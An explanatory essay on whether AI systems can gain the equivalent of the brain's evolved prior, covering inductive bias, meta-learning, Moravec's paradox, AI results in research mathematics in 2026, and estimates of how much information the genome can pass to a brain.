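# Can Fast Artificial Systems Acquire the Prior That Evolution Gave the Brain?

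## Priors, learning and the two timescales of the brain

An evolved prior is the part of a brain's starting structure, learning rules and drives that an animal inherits through its genome. It lets a spider hunt from birth and a colt walk within hours, before either could learn much from experience. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), usually start with connections set to random values and get most of their abilities from data. A modern form of the old argument about nature and nurture is whether machines need something like an evolved prior, and whether their speed lets them acquire it or do without it.

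The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that clever learning algorithms explain little of it. Decades earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec had gone further, claiming that perception and movement, which evolved over a long time, are the hard part of intelligence and that reasoning is a thin layer on top. Many builders of neural networks have instead looked for a general learning method that could start from nearly nothing.

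### Why every learner has to assume something

A prior is what a learner assumes before it sees any data. The learner may be an animal, a person or a computer program. Its assumptions may be explicit probabilities or implicit in how it is built.

A puzzle that Zador uses shows why no learner can do without them. Two programs see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and have to predict the next one. One program considers only straight lines, and it predicts 10. The other considers every polynomial up to the fourth degree, which includes all curves of this form, where x is the position in the sequence:

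f(x) = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

The product in brackets is zero at positions 1 to 4, so the curve passes through all four numbers whatever the value of c. At position 5 the product is 24 and the prediction is 10 + 24c, which is 10 if c is 0 and 42 if c is 4/3. Other values of c give every other number, and the four data points give no reason to prefer one value over another.

Probability theory gives the same result. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under that hypothesis. The line and the curve both reproduce the four numbers exactly, so the data multiply their prior probabilities by the same factor. A learner that favoured the line a thousand to one before seeing the data still favours it by the same odds afterwards.

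An inductive bias is any feature of a learner that breaks such ties by making it favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Gordon and Desjardins (1995) quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. A program with no bias would have to keep every function that passes through the four points, so it could repeat those points but not predict new ones.

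A learner with the right bias needs less data. Two numbers determine a straight line, so the first program could have predicted 10 after seeing only 2 and 4. The second program needs five numbers, because a fourth-degree polynomial has five free coefficients. If the sequence is the even numbers, assuming a straight line reduces the data needed from five numbers to two. This is a difference in sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

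But suppose the fifth number is 42. The second program needs no further data, while the first will never succeed however many numbers it sees, because no straight line fits them. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) described this problem in programs that express concepts in a fixed language. Such a program cannot learn a concept that its language cannot describe. Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* that a narrow set of hypotheses speeds learning only if it contains the correct one. Zador cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no learning method escapes this problem, since each does badly on some distribution of data. So whether a prior is good depends on the world it is used in, and an evolved prior fits the worlds in which an animal's ancestors lived.

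One can often infer a learner's bias from its guesses. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learner who hears that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to propose another. The guess "3,4 -> 5" suggests a bias towards counting, while "3,4 -> 3" suggests a bias towards strings that share characters with the original. Many studies compare people and machines this way, by giving both the same few examples and looking at what each guesses next.

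Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn from trillions of words, while Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner needs 10 million to 100 million. They attribute the difference to inductive bias, but that is probably not the full explanation. Botvinick and colleagues, writing about programs that learn from rewards, identify a separate cause: the usual training method has to change a network in very small steps, because large ones would overwrite what it had learned before. Some of the extra data may therefore be needed because the training method is slow, not because the network lacks a prior, so the ratio of words is at best a loose measure of what evolution supplied.

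### The parts of a learning machine

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by links. Each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights and a threshold for each unit are the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store everything it has learned. Zador counts N² weights and N thresholds in a network of N units where every unit connects to every other, so a thousand units have 1,001,000 parameters. Modern networks have millions to trillions of parameters.

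A training run is the process that takes a network from its starting weights to its final ones. The computer feeds in data, scores the output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. Researchers usually measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP. Five things determine how the run turns out, and each has a rough counterpart in an animal.

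| Part of the machine | What it does | Rough counterpart in an animal |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Fixes which units can affect which | The wiring plan of the brain |
| Initial weights | Set the strength of each link before training | Strengths of connections at birth |
| Learning rule | Turns each score into changes of the weights | The ways in which connections change with use |
| Loss or reward function | Supplies the score | Drives and feelings such as hunger and pain |
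| Data | Supply the examples or experiences | What happens to the animal during its life |

An evolved prior can sit in any of the first four rows, and it also extends into the fifth. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that newborn babies turn towards faces and speech, so an inherited preference already selects the data from which the child will learn.

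Learning from scratch means training that starts from random weights, without knowledge of the task supplied by people or by earlier training. A system trained this way still has a prior, because the other rows of the table still apply. The standard example is the convolutional network, a design for images that uses the same small pattern detector at every position. What it learns about an edge in one corner of a picture therefore applies immediately to every other corner. Its designers built that assumption in by hand, and Botvinick and colleagues credit it with the initial impulse for the revival of neural networks.

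Biases can also come from training. In pretraining, engineers train a model to predict a large body of data before they adapt it to particular tasks. Griffiths and colleagues argue that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from one trained from scratch, including biases that let it learn a rule from a few examples. Experiments that train networks from scratch on little data may therefore be a poor guide to what pretrained networks can learn from the same data.

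### Two loops

Animals acquire what they know on two timescales. The faster process, or inner loop, is learning by one individual during its lifetime or one model during its training run. The slower process, or outer loop, is a search that changes the learner between lifetimes or runs. In animals, this search is evolution, which Zador describes as a kind of trial-and-error learning in which the reward is the number of offspring.

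Dupoux and colleagues write the two loops as one nested optimisation problem. Let φ stand for the information in the genome and θ for the changeable state of the brain. Slightly simplified, their scheme is:

- at birth, θ₀ = Init(φ)
- during life, θₖ₊₁ = Update(θₖ, experience), repeated until the last step, K
- across generations, search for the φ that minimises a loss L(θ₀, …, θ_K)

The loss L measures how badly the whole life went. In the full version, φ also specifies a controller that stays the same throughout life and determines when the rest of the system learns and what it learns from.

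The inner loop has to run from start to finish before the outer loop receives a score, so each life provides only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect that an artificial version would need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of learning steps. Evolution could work this way because, on Zador's account, it drew on quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Natural selection can act on the connections between nerve cells only through the genome, which holds far less information than the wiring it helps to build. Experience can change a particular connection directly.

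Whether an ability should come from evolution or learning depends on how fast the world changes. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth and another that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If both end at the same level, the first outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage when it leads to a higher final level, as it does for facts that evolution could not have encoded in the genome. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn where the fruit grows.

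Animals can also acquire priors within a lifetime. In an experiment that Botvinick and colleagues retell, the psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, for six rounds, and then replaced them with a new pair. After many pairs, a monkey needed to look under only one object to know which to choose from then on. It had slowly learned how that kind of problem works, so it could solve each new instance quickly. Machine-learning researchers call the same approach meta-learning. They train a system across many tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. Because meta-learning runs an outer loop without a genome, it is an obvious candidate for an artificial substitute for evolution.

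Researchers disagree about whether training a neural network corresponds to evolution or to learning within a lifetime. Dupoux and colleagues place training in the inner loop. They describe the outer loop of present-day AI as the researchers themselves, who try designs, publish results and build on each other's work. The AI researcher Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, instead compares training to evolution and human learning to in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a task from the text in front of it while its weights stay fixed. Buckman concedes that the match is imperfect, since large models have more parameters than human DNA could hold and begin a session far more capable than a newborn. Zador takes a position between these two and suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as supervised learning for the standard method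 of training on labelled examples.

The choice changes what counts as a fair comparison. If training corresponds to a childhood, a model that reads trillions of words looks inefficient beside a child who hears a hundred million. If training corresponds to evolution, the experience of all the child's ancestors must also be counted, and the child's advantage may vanish or reverse. Zador's reading seems the safest for a network that starts from random weights, because a single training run has to supply both what an animal would inherit and what it would learn.

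### The basic quantities

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, the nerve cells that carry its signals. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced this figure to a study of only four male brains, which supports an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A study of five female brains with the same method gave a range of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference.

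Synapses, the connections between neurons, are harder to count. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) cites a standard textbook figure of about 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion, for the whole brain, and another source's figure of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ for the neocortex alone. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* estimates 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. By any of these estimates, the brain has at least a hundred times as many synapses as a trillion-parameter model has weights, though a weight is only a crude equivalent of a synapse.

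Evolution, the outer loop, has been shaping nervous systems since the first neurons appeared, which the prevailing view puts at about 600 million years ago (Bennett, 2021, *Five Breakthroughs*). Budd (2015), in *Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems*, warns that the timing is contested and favours a later origin, near the end of the Ediacaran period, which ended about 539 million years ago. Either date leaves room for several million successive human lifetimes, and most of the ancestors in that line lived much shorter lives than people do.

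### What the question divides into

Whether fast artificial systems can acquire an equivalent of the evolved prior depends on the answers to four narrower questions.

- What did animals inherit? This is partly a matter of quantity, since the genome limits how much can pass from parent to offspring, and partly a matter of content: wiring, learning rules, drives, or particular pieces of knowledge.
- What is the inheritance worth to a learner? The natural measure is the data or computation that it saves. Worth and size can be far apart. "Consider only straight lines" is a very short instruction, and in the number puzzle it removed more than half of the need for data.
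- What can speed replace? A faster computer gets through more examples and more simulated lives in a day. It does not make a physical experiment finish sooner, and steps that depend on one another have to wait their turn however many processors run side by side.
- How could a machine get an equivalent? People can design the structure by hand, as they did with convolutional networks. A computer can search for it in an outer loop of its own. Or a model can learn from text, pictures and recordings made by people, whose brains already had the evolved prior when they made them.

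## The argument that evolution did the hardest part

Many AI researchers believe that evolution solved the hardest problems of intelligence long before there were people. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Perception and movement are hundreds of millions of years old, while abstract thought is perhaps a hundred thousand years old and written mathematics only a few thousand.
2. The longer natural selection has acted on an ability, the more improvement the inherited brain contains for it.
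3. The more of this improvement an ability depends on, the harder it is for engineers to reproduce.
4. So perception and movement are the hard part of intelligence, and abstract thought is comparatively easy to add.

If this is right, a network that starts from random weights lacks the part of a mind that is hardest to produce and has to make up for it with data and computation. Few people dispute the relative ages, but it is doubtful that greater age implies more improvement, or that more improvement implies greater difficulty.

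### Moravec, Brooks and the newborn zebra

Moravec observed that computers of the 1980s could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. He explained it in his book *Mind Children* (1988), in a passage that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". He argued that reasoning works only because this older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it, and that it seems difficult only because people are new to it. The figure of a billion years is too high, since neurons have not existed for that long.

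In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a similar conclusion from the timing of evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and other vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and the immediate predecessors of the great apes only 18 million years ago. Writing is about 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that language, problem solving and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once an animal can move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. He judged moving and sensing to be the harder part because evolution took far longer to produce them.

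A more recent version of the argument starts from newborn animals. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the example of a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of being born. He thinks this ability is "baked in" and that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. The zebra is good evidence that animals inherit working abilities, but weaker evidence that those abilities were hard to produce, because a newborn inherits them whether they were easy or difficult for evolution to find.

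In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil argues that we can expect evolution to have heavily optimised an ability only if it meets two conditions. The ability must be old, because natural selection is slow. Even resistance to antibiotics, which is enormously valuable to bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to spread in a laboratory. Doing it better must also have brought a large gain in survival or reproduction. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil's explanation is that a good communicator gains little in a species whose other members communicate badly. Perception and movement meet both conditions, but the kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new.

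Erdil also explains why people misjudge which tasks are hard. Strong selection on a trait leaves little variation in it, so nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as anyone else's, whereas one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. People judge difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so they think chess is harder than language and language is harder than controlling muscles. Erdil believes the true order is the reverse. As a rough forecast, machines should take over a task sooner if the gap between typical and excellent people with the same training is wider. In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics, research and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

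Erdil estimates that the leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least as much computation as a human brain and much more data. If their algorithms had been as good as the brain's, they would have been superhuman across the board. They were not, so Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. This argument, which does not depend on dates, supports the view that evolution found something valuable, but it does not establish how long a competent engineer would need to find it.

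### Does evolutionary time measure difficulty?

Brooks's 3.5-billion-year calendar starts too early, because almost 3 billion of those years had passed before the first vertebrates, and for most of that time no organism had a neuron. Natural selection cannot have been improving vision or walking in creatures without eyes or legs, so the delay must have had another cause. Karpathy, drawing on the biochemist Nick Lane's books, pointed out to Patel that bacteria existed for two billion years without giving rise to anything like an animal. Animals have been around for perhaps a tenth of the Earth's history, which made Karpathy wonder whether intelligence was so difficult to evolve on that timescale.

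Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, remarked that anyone who could build a squirrel would be most of the way to human-level AI. Building on this, Patel argued that if animals with capable brains appeared soon after oxygen levels rose, about 600 million years ago, then the learning algorithm may be quite simple and may have evolved almost as soon as the chemistry allowed. The dates fit less well than Patel suggests. In Brooks's timeline, the first mammals came about 300 million years after the first fish, which is plenty of time for difficult changes to the brain to evolve.

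The timing of human reasoning also supports opposite conclusions, depending on the starting point. Reasoning can look like an easy addition because it appeared soon after the great apes, or like the hardest thing evolution has produced, since it came more than three billion years after the first cells and in only one lineage out of millions. Karpathy leans towards the second view and would have expected evolution to get stuck on animals with bigger muscles.

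How late an ability evolved may have little to do with how difficult it is. Ravens are very clever and have brains quite unlike those of primates, so something like intelligence may have evolved more than once. Patel cites the writer Gwern and the researcher Carl Shulman for the idea that birds also have brains that would work well at a larger size, but that a bird with a much bigger brain could not fly. Human ancestors had hands and could use extra intelligence to make tools. On this account, when an ability appeared depends on when it became advantageous. The evidence also has a sampling problem, because only a species that evolved intelligence can ask how long it took.

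Even an accurate measure of the effort evolution needed to solve a problem would not show how much an engineer would need. Natural selection works through small inherited changes, each of which must produce an animal that can survive, and it gets little information from each life. Engineers can copy a finished design, change many parts at once and test components separately. The time evolution took is therefore closer to an upper limit on a problem's difficulty than to an estimate of it. Erdil adds that a long period of selection matters only if the design could still be improved. If evolution reached a nearly optimal design early, the hundreds of millions of years that followed added very little.

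Computer vision is the best-known case in which an ability's evolutionary age poorly predicted how hard it would be for machines. Vision is ancient and animals depend on it heavily, so researchers used to cite it as a standard example of Moravec's paradox. Then, around 2012, neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, and attributes the delay mainly to the late adoption of graphics processors for training. This shows that machines can acquire an old ability without an evolved prior. Object recognition is only one part of vision, however, so it does not show that machines have matched the whole visual system.

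### Is there a paradox to explain?

Narayanan's more basic objection is that nobody has tested whether the paradox is true. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot one against the other. Researchers have instead relied on examples they find interesting, which come from only two of the four possible groups. They talk about playing football, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and about searching the web, which is hard for people and easy for machines. They rarely mention noughts and crosses, which is easy for both, or predicting hit songs, which is hard for both.

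This kind of selection can create a pattern that is absent from the full set of tasks. Suppose 400 tasks are spread evenly over the four groups, a hundred in each. A task's difficulty for people is then unrelated to its difficulty for machines. If one leaves out the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other, so the correlation is perfectly negative.

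The objection rules out treating the paradox as a general law, or predicting the next breakthrough by asking what people find difficult. It is weaker against Erdil's version. Erdil thinks that tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for machines too, and that natural selection hides this correlation by making people unusually good at a few things. That could be true even if most tasks were either easy for both people and machines or hard for both. But nobody has tested this claim systematically either, and Erdil calls the whole picture speculative.

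Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy to add. Moravec had praised programs such as STRIPS, a planner that could work out how to stack blocks. Such programs worked only in small worlds with complete rules, because open-ended reasoning needs common sense. Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a system could learn without the older abilities underneath it.

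If so, Moravec was wrong to think that machine reasoning was nearly solved, but the claim about evolution becomes stronger. Moravec and Brooks both held that reasoning is simple only for a creature that already perceives and acts. A machine that can't perceive and act should then struggle to reason too, and evolution would have done the hardest part of reasoning as well as of perception and action.

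### Skills too new to have evolved

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, reaches a different conclusion by considering how long ago human skills evolved. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he accepted that evolution may have given people a remarkable prior for vision, hearing and movement. He remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his life at home and seen very little of the world. Such a prior may be why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours.

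But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and Sutskever thinks they learn them much better than AI models do, even where the models perform better. These skills did not exist for nearly all of human evolution, so natural selection cannot have prepared the brain for them specifically. Sutskever concludes that people probably learn well because of some better general method, and "not so much a complicated prior".

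The brain's learning rules are inherited, so a better learning method would also be part of the evolved prior. Sutskever doubts only that this prior has to be large or specific to particular tasks. Its size and specificity matter to engineers because researchers might discover one general principle by thinking and experimenting, while thousands of separate adaptations might require a search more like evolution's.

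Sutskever thinks that evolution supplied some specific things, such as emotions. A man who lost the ability to feel emotion after brain damage could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever compares emotions to a value function, which in machine learning is a running estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. Evolution may have built in part of this estimate. Sutskever suggests that emotions remain useful in a world so different from the one they evolved in because they are fairly simple.

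Erdil's view that evolution left people poorly equipped for mathematics is compatible with Sutskever's view that people learn it well. Erdil is talking about the level that people reach, and Sutskever about how little data they need to reach it. Someone can learn quickly from a few textbooks and still end up far below what is possible.

The usual reply to Sutskever is that a new skill can use old brain circuits. Reading is only a few thousand years old, but skilled readers of very different scripts use much the same area of visual cortex. Dehaene and Cohen (2007), in *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps*, argue that reading and arithmetic take over brain areas that evolved for related purposes, such as recognising shapes or judging quantities. A geometer may likewise depend on a sense of space that evolved for moving around. If so, people could be good at mathematics because of a complicated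 prior, even though none of it evolved for mathematics.

Selection also affects which new skills people have. Mathematicians developed the subjects that human minds could make progress in, and teachers kept the notations that pupils could follow. Mathematics therefore probably fits the human brain better than most unfamiliar problems do.

The reply weakens Sutskever's argument but does not defeat it. A set of old circuits that helps with walking, algebra and programming already functions much like a general learning method, and the more new skills it supports, the less the distinction matters. Researchers cannot distinguish the two explanations by the age of a skill, but they could do so by building particular structures into a learner and measuring how much less data it needs for unrelated tasks.

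### The mathematical results of 2026

Research mathematics is one of the clearest examples of an ability with no long evolutionary history, and in 2026 AI systems became superhuman at solving its open problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them, and counted how many had been solved. Of the top 100, 32 were solved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most solved in any previous year was four.

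| Rank of problem | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96-fold |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39-fold |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57-fold |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47-fold |

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

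The machines did more than find counterexamples. Explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results among Binder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts a similar proportion in OpenAI's release of October 6, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model failed on roughly nine out of ten.

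These results agree with Erdil's forecast, and so does the amount of computation they took. For nine problems with usable data, Binder estimates that finding a solution took an average of 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, worth about $110. Binder's low estimate of the human effort needed is 0.37 years of full-time research, or about 2.7 million seconds at 2,000 hours a year. Erdil puts the brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so a mathematician would use 2.7 × 10²⁰ to 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is 10 to 1,000 times as much as the machine. The comparison leaves out failed attempts, the training of the model, and the education of the mathematician. It also leaves out the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, whose solution took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Even so, the result is roughly what one would expect if evolution had never adapted the brain to mathematics.

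But mathematics is unusual in more than its evolutionary age. Mathematicians write down their methods in detail, which gives models a lot to learn from, and computers can check proofs, which gives models reliable feedback. Narayanan suspects that a shortage of such checks, rather than anything biological, limits machine reasoning in fields like law. Vision is old, but machines had many labelled photographs to learn from, and they became good at recognising objects more than a decade before they became good at research mathematics. Planning a wedding is a recent skill, but it offers little checkable feedback, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that models which can solve the hardest mathematical problems still struggle with it. Differences in data and feedback fit these two cases better than age does, although wedding planning also draws on old social abilities. The success of machines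 in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that evolutionary time in particular determines what is hard for them.

The models also had a great deal of human help. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to OpenAI's release, the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. The trick and two papers that used it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as possible. In a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of Stepanov's earlier argument for a related problem. Alpöge chose the setting and the two ideas to combine, and Claude then supplied key steps that Alpöge found astonishing.

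So a machine without an evolved brain can take human mathematics much further than people have. The 2026 results don't show that it could have started mathematics, because people with evolved brains developed the subject from counting, measuring and drawing, and the models learned from what people had written. Karpathy calls this kind of pretraining a crude but practical substitute for evolution. The results also do little to weaken Sutskever's claim about learning, because the models had far more mathematical text to learn from than any mathematician could read in a lifetime. A fairer test of both questions would be a system that developed mathematics from its own experience of shapes and quantities, without human text, and none of the 2026 results came from such a system.

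## How much information the genome can pass to a brain

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which can be one of four letters. Picking one letter out of four takes two bits, so the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.78 gigabytes. Everything parents pass on through their DNA has to fit into that space, including the instructions for building the liver and the immune system.

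Each letter of the genome can be stored in two bits. Some discussions of AI put the genome at 3 gigabytes because they count the size of a text file, which uses eight bits per letter. A person has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the second adds very little information because any two people's DNA is about 99.6% identical, according to Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?*. The essay also explains why some people claim that DNA can be compressed by more than 99% and others by only about 25%. The high figures come from programs that store one reference genome and record only how each individual differs from it. Those figures don't apply here, because a prior that everyone shares still takes up space in each person's DNA.

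### The part that concerns the brain

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) points out that much of the sequence is probably random to some degree. Biologists can detect natural selection on less than 15% of the human genome, and one study the paper cites puts the share at 8.2%. At two bits per base pair, 15% of the genome is 116 megabytes and 8.2% is 64 megabytes.

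The true figure could be lower, because different sequences can often do the same job, so a useful stretch of DNA holds less than two bits per base pair. It could also be higher, because selection may act on thousands of other sites too weakly to detect at any single one, and together those sites could hold considerable information.

A much smaller estimate comes from *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a published chat between the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky started from 750 megabytes and assumed that 90% of it is junk and that a tenth of the rest describes how to wire a brain, which leaves 7.5 megabytes. Both percentages are round guesses, and the second is weaker because many genes that help build the brain also help build other organs. If half of the DNA under detectable selection mattered to the brain, the total would be 32 to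 58 megabytes. A fair range is therefore a few megabytes to about a hundred.

Even the top of that range is tiny compared with the information needed to describe the brain's wiring. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a simple list of the receiving neuron at each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, without recording the strength of any connection.

| Item | Calculation | Size |
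|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's estimate for brain wiring | 1% of 750 MB | 7.5 MB |
| DNA under detectable selection | 8.2% to 15% of 775 MB | 64–116 MB |
| Whole human genome | 3.1 billion × 2 bits | 775 MB |
| AI model with a trillion parameters | 10¹² × 16 bits | 2,000,000 MB |
| List of synapses in a human brain | 10¹⁴ × 36 bits | 450,000,000 MB |

The list is almost 600,000 times as large as the whole genome and 60 million times as large as Yudkowsky's estimate. Small animals do not have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A table with one bit for every possible connection between them would take about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million.

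Leading AI companies rarely publish the size of their models, so the table uses a round figure of a trillion parameters. Such a model is about 2,600 times as large as the human genome. But its weights, like the synapses of an adult, include everything it has learned. It is fairer to compare the genome with the code that sets up the network before training, which can be a few hundred lines long, not counting the software libraries it uses. By this measure, people inherit more information than engineers usually give a network before training.

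### How fast selection can add information

The size of the genome limits how much information it can hold. Several researchers have looked for a second limit, on how quickly natural selection can put information there. The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured genetic information by how unlikely it is to arise by chance. Suppose a fraction p of a population carries a useful variant of a gene. Without selection, the variant would eventually take over with probability p. If selection makes it take over, the gain is log₂(1/p) bits. In the simplest case, the loss of fitness that the population bears during the replacement adds up to ln(1/p) over all the generations involved. Dividing the gain by the cost gives:

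information gained per generation = L / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 L bits

L is the substitutional load, the loss of fitness per generation while better variants replace worse ones. Kimura took it to be 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. From this he estimated that the ancestors of today's higher animals had gained around 10⁸ bits (12.5 megabytes) of genetic information for the whole body since the Cambrian period began, about 500 million years ago.

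R. P. Worden reached a similar limit in 1995. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection has picked one child in eight, which is worth log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In general:

information gained per generation ≤ log₂(1 / fraction that survives)

The limit applies to the species as a whole, so a larger population does not raise it. Many deaths are accidents unrelated to genes. Worden concluded that any one part of an organism's make-up usually gains only a small fraction of a bit per generation.

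At one bit per generation, evolution could have added very little genetic information to the human line since it split from chimpanzees. Five million years of separate evolution contain about 250,000 generations of 20 years each, enough to add 31 kilobytes, about the size of a 5,000-word text file. That total would have to cover changes to the rest of the body as well as the brain.

Yudkowsky tried to derive a limit on the genome's total information from this speed limit in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). Copying errors damage about one base in 10⁸ per generation, and selection has to remove the damage as fast as it appears. If each harmful mutation takes one death to remove, and selection supplies about one bit per generation, mammals can maintain only about 10⁸ meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes.

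The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the argument confuses two senses of information. A limit on how many possibilities selection can eliminate does not limit how much of the DNA is meaningful, just as a long program may contain many bits that nobody chose individually. A computer simulation then contradicted the bound itself. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution*, which summarizes the discussion, traces the error to the assumption that one death removes one mutation. Individuals with many harmful mutations are the most likely to die, so a single death can remove many mutations.

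If individuals carry N harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the number varies between individuals by about √N. Removing the half of the population with the most mutations therefore lowers the average by roughly √N in one generation. Under these ideal conditions, the amount of DNA that selection can maintain grows with 1/μ², where μ is the mutation rate, not with 1/μ as Yudkowsky had assumed. With μ at 10⁻⁸, this limit is far larger than any genome.

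The physicist David MacKay had already applied similar reasoning to gains. In his model, which Andrews and Salzberg later generalised, each genome is a string of G bits. An individual's fitness is the number of bits that are correct, and the fitter half of each generation survives. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation, which agrees with Worden. With sexual reproduction, a child gets each bit at random from one parent or the other, so children of the same parents differ in fitness by an amount on the order of √G. Selecting the fitter half therefore adds on the order of √G bits per generation. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is about 10,000 bits instead of one.

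Worden replied that MacKay's model does not apply to real organisms because it assumes that every bit adds the same amount to fitness whatever the other bits are. The objection has some merit for brains in particular, because a gene that guides nerve fibres to a target is useful only if other genes build the target.

Hledík and colleagues prove a limit that does not depend on how genes interact. They define information, D, by how far selection has moved the population away from the states it would reach by chance. The gain in one generation then satisfies:

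ΔD ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, k is 2 if both parents are subject to selection, and C measures how much relative fitness varies between individuals. The factor N makes this limit far higher than Kimura's and Worden's. Selection can yield up to N bits per unit of C when it slightly changes the frequencies of thousands of variants, but only one bit per unit when it spreads a single variant through the whole population in one generation, which takes very strong selection. With an effective population of 10,000 and C at 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, which would be enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some later reversed direction.

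Selection theory does not show that the evolved prior is small. Kimura's rate gives about 12 megabytes in half a billion years, while the more general limit allows 75 megabytes in a million generations. Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes depends on his two guesses. The only firm limit is the size of the genome.

### The genomic bottleneck as an algorithm

Zador named the mismatch between genome and wiring the genomic bottleneck. He argues that because a mammal's genome cannot list the connections in its brain, it has to contain rules for making them. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Other rules link cells that carry matching molecules on their surfaces, or repeat one small circuit across a brain region. Zador and his colleagues also suspected that the bottleneck is useful, because a description too short to record every detail of a network might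 keep only the features that matter most.

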